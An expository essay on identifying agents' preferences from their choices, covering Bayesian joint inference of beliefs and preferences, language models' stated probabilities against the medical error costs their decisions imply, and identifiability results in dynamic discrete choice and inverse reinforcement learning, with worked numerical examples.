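An observer who suspects that an agent is mistaken can try to infer its beliefs and preferences together. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) do this by considering many possible agents with different utilities, beliefs and responses to temptation. For each possible agent, they calculate how likely it would be to take the observed actions, then use Bayes' rule to update the probability that it matches the observed agent.

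In one example, a man takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian cafe. He may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open, or he may have known it was closed and taken this route to avoid the temptation of a donut shop on the shorter one. The inferences about belief and preference depend on each other. If he was confident that the noodle shop was open, the best explanation of his route is that he likes noodles a lot, but if he thought it was closed, his route is no evidence about whether he likes them.

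Evans and colleagues compared their model with human judgments. They showed 40 people this route and another 31 people a route that ended at the more distant of two branches of a donut chain. The subjects, who didn't know what the walker believed, explained his behavior in their own words. For the donut route, one subject suggested that the walker didn't know about the closer branch. Both the subjects and the model favored explanations based on false beliefs or on preferences over those based on temptation.

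In a separate experiment, 120 people saw similar routes. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had already seen him behave as if he preferred the vegetarian cafe. They rated temptation, or the wish to avoid it, as the best explanation. So what people know about an agent's beliefs and past choices seems to affect which preferences they infer from its behavior.

These results suggest that the model reasons somewhat as people do, but not that either is right, since the walker was fictional and had no true preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard than human judgment. Joint inference also can't distinguish explanations that predict the same choices. If Ann and Ben never make mistakes, seeing them choose umbrellas doesn't change the relative probability of their two explanations.

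### Asking for probabilities

The observer could ask Ann and Ben how likely they think rain is. Their answers distinguish Ann from Ben if both state the probabilities they act on. But people may answer carelessly or say what they hope will happen, and paying them for accuracy brings back the problem of state-dependent utility. Baccelli notes that strict revealed preference methods exclude verbal reports, whereas Robert Nau holds that we can learn true probabilities only from such reports.

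Stated probabilities can at least be tested. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether a nearly rational agent could believe the probabilities that a language model states and still act as the model does. One requirement is that the stated probability reflect everything relevant the agent knows. Suppose Ann states a 30 per cent chance of rain on many days, but among those days it rains more often when she takes her umbrella. She must then be acting on information that her stated probability leaves out.

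In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) use language models' stated probabilities to infer how the models weigh medical errors. They gave four models released in 2025 information about patients who might have heart disease, diabetes, or one of two childhood conditions. They asked each model for the probability of illness and, separately, asked it to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. They then used the logit rule to find the penalties for a false positive, a false negative and a deferral that best explained the decisions.

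For example, suppose the loss is 1 for a false positive, 4 for a false negative and 0.5 for a deferral. At a 5 per cent probability of illness, the expected losses are 0.95 for diagnosing it, 0.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should rule it out. At 30 per cent it should defer, and at 80 per cent it should diagnose the illness. An observer can infer only the ratios between the losses from the model's decisions, because scaling the losses and the random errors by the same factor leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

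Yamin and colleagues checked how often each model made the decision that would minimize its expected cost. They did this with the costs the model said it would use and with the costs they had fitted, and then fitted costs again after telling the model the true probability of illness:

| Model | With the costs it reported | With fitted costs | With fitted costs, after being told the true probability |
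|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 91% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 99% |

The fitted costs describe the models' decisions better than the costs the models reported. The models usually reported a higher cost of false negatives, relative to false positives, than their decisions implied. But the results for fitted costs may overstate how well the method works, because some models almost always deferred in some domains, and a very low cost of deferral is enough to explain that.

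Instructions to use particular costs usually moved the models' fitted costs in the right direction, but often too little or too far. Even with high reasoning, GPT-5's fitted costs moved in the wrong direction in 12.5 per cent of settings. The actual benefit of these instructions tended to be larger where the fitted costs predicted a larger benefit, with a correlation of 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when Yamin and colleagues used the costs fitted after the instructions, so the models' failure to adopt the requested costs explains much of the gap between the predicted and actual benefits.

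Yamin and colleagues predicted how much models would benefit from being told the true probability. When they assumed that this would improve the models' beliefs without changing their costs, the predicted benefit had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual benefit. The correlation was 0.75 when they let the costs change too. With a probability in the prompt, the models acted as if deferral had become more costly. An observer who supplies probabilities to isolate an agent's preferences may therefore change those preferences.

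The method also assumes that the models act on the probabilities they state. Yamin and colleagues found that random errors of about 10 per cent in the stated probabilities changed the typical fitted cost ratios by at most 2.5 per cent. A consistent bias would be more serious. If a model had to choose between the two diagnoses without deferring, and always acted on odds of illness four times as high as those it stated, the fitted cost of a false negative relative to a false positive would be four times its true value.

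*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) offers some reassurance about the most capable models. It infers a model's belief about each case from many of its responses, then measures how much of that belief's predictive power a single stated probability retains. The stated probability retained over 90 per cent for the best models but was a much poorer substitute for weak models, whose behavior was also less closely related to the inferred belief.

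## Choices made in sequence

When Ann took an apple from a bowl, her choice didn't affect what she could choose later, but many decisions do affect later options. Suppose she decides each day whether to exercise or rest. If she exercises, she will be fit the next day, and if she rests, she will be unfit. An observer who sees her exercise can't tell whether she enjoys it or puts up with it to be fit the next day.

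A *state* is the situation in which the agent chooses, such as being fit or unfit, and an *action* is one of the options in that state. The data are *conditional choice probabilities*, or how often the agent takes each action in each state. The *reward* for an action is the utility the agent gets from it immediately. We assume that Ann cares about the expected sum of her rewards after multiplying each reward t days away by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. We also assume that she and the observer know how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

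Economists call this kind of problem *dynamic discrete choice*. Computer scientists call the task of inferring the rewards *inverse reinforcement learning* and call the full list of choice probabilities a *policy*.

### More rewards than probabilities

Suppose an agent chooses among J + 1 actions in each of K states. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the observer learns J independent numbers per state, or J·K in all. But every action has an unknown reward in every state, so there are (J + 1)·K unknowns. With ten states and three actions, the observer has 20 independent probabilities from which to work out 30 rewards.

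With ten states, adding an action provides ten more choice probabilities but also ten more unknown rewards, so one number per state remains undetermined. These numbers affect how much the agent seems to care about the future. In a one-off choice, only a single number is undetermined, and it is harmless because adding the same amount to every option's utility doesn't change the agent's choices.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits a given policy. Their agent follows the logit rule, applied to the long-run value of each action instead of its immediate utility. (In their model this is because the agent gets a bonus for varying its actions, which we give a weight of 1.) The rewards that fit are

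r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′) | s, a].

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes a in s, and log is the natural logarithm. The function v gives each state's long-run value to the agent. The next state is s′, and E[v(s′) | s, a] is the average of v over the states that a might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Cao and colleagues prove that for any v the observer picks, exactly one reward function produces both the observed policy and those values.

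The formula follows from the logit rule. The long-run value of an action is Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[v(s′) | s, a]. Under the logit rule, π(a|s) is exp(Q(s, a)) divided by the sum of exp(Q(s, b)) over all actions b in s, and v(s) is the logarithm of that sum. So log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − v(s), and substituting for Q(s, a) and rearranging gives the formula.

Suppose Ann exercises on 73 per cent of the days when she is fit and 50 per cent of the days when she isn't, and γ is 0.5. (A realistic daily figure would be much closer to 1, but this keeps the arithmetic simple.) The table applies the formula with two choices of v:

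| State and action | State tomorrow | How often | Reward if v is 0 in both states | Reward if v(fit) = 2 and v(unfit) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit, exercises | fit | 73% | −0.31 | 0.69 |
| Fit, rests | unfit | 27% | −1.31 | 0.69 |
| Unfit, exercises | fit | 50% | −0.69 | −1.69 |
| Unfit, rests | unfit | 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |

On the first account, Ann likes exercise when she is fit, is indifferent to it when she isn't, and has no reason to care whether she will be fit tomorrow. On the second, she never likes exercise more than rest and dislikes it when she is unfit, but she does it because she values being fit.

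The second account produces the right choices. When Ann is fit, exercise has a long-run value of 0.69 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.69 and rest has a value of 0.69 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.69. The difference is 1, so she exercises 73 per cent of the time. When she is unfit, exercise has a value of −1.69 + 1 = −0.69, the same as rest, so she exercises half the time. The long-run values of being fit and unfit are also correct, because log(exp(1.69) + exp(0.69)) is 2 and log(exp(−0.69) + exp(−0.69)) is 0.

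Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods in effect treat v as constant. Researchers who use these methods assume, often without saying so, that the agent is short-sighted.

With one-off choices, the observer could learn more by varying the option set, but that doesn't help here. Going from the first account to the second raises the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, which is 2 when Ann is fit and 0 when she isn't. The differences between actions stay the same, so both accounts predict the same choice from whichever actions remain available. If Ann could also swim, the observer would learn nothing about v by removing that option, whether for a day or permanently.

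### What the observer has to assume

In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002), Magnac and Thesmar worked out exactly what economists must assume to identify an agent's preferences from choices made in sequence. In their model, the utility of each action is the sum of a part that depends on the state and a random shock that the agent sees but the observer doesn't. Shocks in different periods are independent, given the state and the action taken. An observer who knows the distribution of the shocks can calculate the differences in long-run value between actions from the choice probabilities, as with the logit rule. But the observer can't tell how much of each difference comes from the present and how much from the future.

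To settle this, the observer must fix the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and one reference action's current utility and its long-run value in the next period. Magnac and Thesmar prove that exactly one set of utilities for the other actions then fits the data. If the observer fixes any of these differently, another set of utilities fits equally well, so the observer can't tell from the choices which assumptions were right. In an extreme case, which they credit to Charles Manski, any agent who cares about the future makes the same choices as some agent who doesn't. The first account of Ann is an example.

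A common way to fix the reference action's reward is to assume that it is the same in every state. If resting is equally pleasant whether or not Ann is fit, the formula requires v(fit) to be 0.62 higher than v(unfit). Exercise is then 0.69 better than rest when she is fit and 0.31 worse when she isn't. This third account fits her choices just as well as the other two do.

Magnac and Thesmar show that an observer who fixes only the discount factor and the distribution of shocks can compare certain plans. Suppose Ann is unfit today. She could exercise today and rest tomorrow, or rest on both days. Both plans leave her unfit the day after, so the rest of her future is the same. On the first account, the first plan is worth −0.69 + 0.5 × (−1.31) = −1.35. On the second, it is worth −1.69 + 0.5 × 0.69, which is also −1.35. Resting on both days is worth −1.04 on both accounts. The observer can therefore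 say that the first plan is 0.31 worse without knowing how Ann feels about exercise.

Researchers usually pick a plausible discount factor. Some try to estimate it with an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that something about the state affects the future but not the current reward. Abbring and Daljord (2020) show that such a restriction can leave more than one discount factor possible. But the restriction can conflict with the data, so the observer can test it. Suppose the observer assumes that being fit makes no difference to how much Ann likes exercise compared with rest. By the formula, the reward for exercise minus the reward for rest is exactly 1 higher when she is fit than when she is not, whatever v and γ are, so her choices refute the assumption.

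When members of a population have different preferences, the observer faces a further ambiguity. Caradonna and Turansick show that, in dynamic discrete choice, their swaps also describe which distributions of preferences the observer can't tell apart.

### Predictions that survive

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, show that the observer can sometimes predict behavior in new conditions without knowing the rewards, depending on what changes. They give examples of predictions that can and can't be made this way, in a model of firms entering and leaving a market and in one of how farmers use land.

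Ann's case shows the difference. Suppose someone pays her for exercising, and the payment is worth 1 unit of utility each time. Or suppose she gets a pill that makes her fit the next day whatever she does. The table gives the percentage of days on which each account predicts she will exercise:

| Account | With payment, when fit | With payment, when unfit | With pill, when fit | With pill, when unfit |
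|---|---|---|---|---|
| v is 0 in both states | 89% | 75% | 73% | 50% |
| v(fit) is 2 higher | 89% | 75% | 50% | 27% |
| Rest is equally pleasant in both states | 89% | 75% | 67% | 42% |

The payment adds a known amount to a reward but doesn't change where the actions lead, so the differences between the accounts still cancel out. The pill changes where resting leads. Ann can now be fit without exercising, so her choice depends only on how much she likes exercise, which differs between the accounts. The prediction therefore depends on the assumption about rest, which had seemed to be a harmless convention.

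Data that don't determine a prediction may still limit it. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues show in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals* how to calculate the range of predictions that fit the data and the observer's assumptions. If the observer assumes nothing about v, Ann might exercise on any share of days after taking the pill. If the observer instead assumes that being fit is at least as valuable to her as being unfit, and that exercising when unfit is at most 1 worse than resting, the range narrows to between 50 and 73 per cent of the days when she is fit.

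### A second environment

The accounts disagree about what Ann would do with the pill, so an observer who sees her take it can decide between them. In general, the observer looks for one reward that explains the agent's choices in two environments. Each environment has its own values, because the same state can lead to different futures, but the reward is the same in both. For every state and action, therefore,

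log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ · E₁[v₁(s′) | s, a] = log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ · E₂[v₂(s′) | s, a],

where the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the environment. With ten states and three actions, this gives 30 equations for 20 unknown values. One unknown always stays free, since adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any choice. Cao and colleagues prove that if the equations leave nothing else free, at most one reward fits both policies, apart from the added constant.

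Ann's two environments give four equations for four unknown values. Three equations determine everything but the constant, and the observer can use the fourth to test whether her reward is the same in both environments. If she exercises on 73 per cent of days when fit and 50 per cent when unfit after taking the pill, only the first account fits. If she exercises on 73 per cent of days in both states, no reward fits, and the observer should conclude that the pill changed her tastes or that the model is wrong.

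The pill can settle the question only if the reward depends on the current state and action alone. Suppose we take the rewards in the first account, add 2 on every day when Ann is fit, and subtract 1 on every day when she will be fit the next day, whatever the reason. Before the pill, this gives the rewards in the second account, because she will be fit the next day only if she exercises. With the pill, she loses the 1 even if she rests, so she exercises as often as on the first account. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, which implies that if rewards may also depend on the next state, some different rewards lead to the same choices no matter which states the actions lead to.

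The observer can also compare agents with the same rewards but different discount factors. Agents with the rewards in the first account would exercise equally often whatever their discount factor, while those with the rewards in the second would exercise more if they cared more about the future. With a discount factor of 0.9, agents in the second account would exercise on 88 per cent of the days when they were fit and 73 per cent of the days when they were unfit.

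A known end date can serve the same purpose. On the last day, Ann has no later days to plan for, so her choices show how much she likes exercise in each state. Once this is known, her choices on the previous day show how much better it is to be fit on the last day. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this is enough to identify the reward. One condition is that the reward stays the same over time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (2025) considers rewards that can change at every step, which gives the observer a separate v to choose for each step, and adds assumptions about how simple the rewards are.

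### When more environments don't help

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned Cao and colleagues' condition into one that is easy to check. With K states, the equations for two environments must include 2K − 1 independent ones. The condition held in all 100 tests with randomly generated environments of 18 states and five actions. It also held for an agent on a grid of 100 squares when the agent's moves were random 20 per cent of the time in one environment and 40 per cent in the other.

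Realistic environments often fail the test because they contain something that changes by itself, such as the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that an observer then can't identify the reward, however many environments are used. Ann gets the same weather whether she exercises or rests, so the observer could add any amount to all her rewards on rainy days without changing the predicted choices. Likewise, if mornings and evenings alternate whatever the agent does, the observer can't learn from its choices how much it likes mornings.

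Clocks also cause problems when only the discount factor varies. In that case, if each action has only one possible result, the condition is that all the states are *linked*. Two states are linked if the agent can choose which of them to enter from some state, or if a chain of such links connects them. Fit and unfit are linked, because Ann chooses between them every day. No one can choose whether morning or evening comes next, so a morning state is never linked to an evening one.

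Even if two environments pass the test, they may be too similar to be useful in practice. Suppose the pill works on only one day in twenty. When Ann is fit, the first account predicts that she will exercise on 73 per cent of days, and the second predicts 72 per cent. The observer would need thousands of observations to tell the two accounts apart. Rolland and colleagues give a stricter version of their test for observers who have only estimates of where the actions lead.

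The observer may still be able to predict behavior. Rolland and colleagues show that an agent's choices in two environments are enough to predict its choices in a third if and only if seeing the third set of choices would reveal nothing more about the reward. They tested this on an agent that moves around a grid while wind also pushes it. The reward was never identifiable, but after four environments with different winds, more environments added no information, and the observer could predict the agent's choices in any other wind.

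The same result held in a model of a firm that invests while its productivity varies at random. Two environments gave 552 independent equations, and identifying the reward required 799, but the observer could still predict how the firm would invest if its productivity varied far more. Under the assumption that the reward was a weighted sum of output, existing capital and new investment, the two environments identified the weights exactly.

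### Choosing the environments

An experimenter who can design the environments needs only a few of them. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that never makes mistakes and whose reward depends only on its state. The agent's behavior reveals which action is best but no choice probabilities, so the observer can at most learn the rewards up to their scale and an added constant. As with one-off choices, the observer must also rule out total indifference.

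The method has two stages. First, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Each environment tests all the pairs at once and eliminates half of the candidates for best state. The experimenter finds the worst state in the same way. In the second stage, the agent can stay in each remaining state for good or take a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. The experimenter adjusts α separately for each state, halving the range of possible rewards each time. With 100 states, about seven environments find the best state, seven find the worst, and seven more measure every other reward to within 1 per cent of the range between them. The number of environments grows with log(d/ε) for d states and an error of ε.

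Few experimenters have that much control. Amin and Singh also consider one who can only add walls to a maze. If an agent always takes the shortest route to a square x, it may care only about x, or it may also like a square y that is on the way. If a new wall makes x 11 steps away and y only four, and the agent goes to y, the observer learns that y also has a reward and how it compares with the reward at x. Amin and Singh propose choosing each maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible, even if the agent responds in the least informative way. They prove that this takes only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

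One experiment simulated an agent in mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best method tested had a largest error of more than 5, on average, when estimating the squares' rewards.

More recent work suggests that the choice of environments can matter more than their number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids with the same kinds of squares in different layouts. The agent's possible routes determine which combinations of squares it can trade off against each other, and therefore what an observer can learn. The first layout rules out more rewards than the second. Every reward that fits the agent's behavior in the first also fits its behavior in the second, so an observer who has already seen the first would learn nothing more from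 the second. However, a reward learned only in the second can fail in the first.
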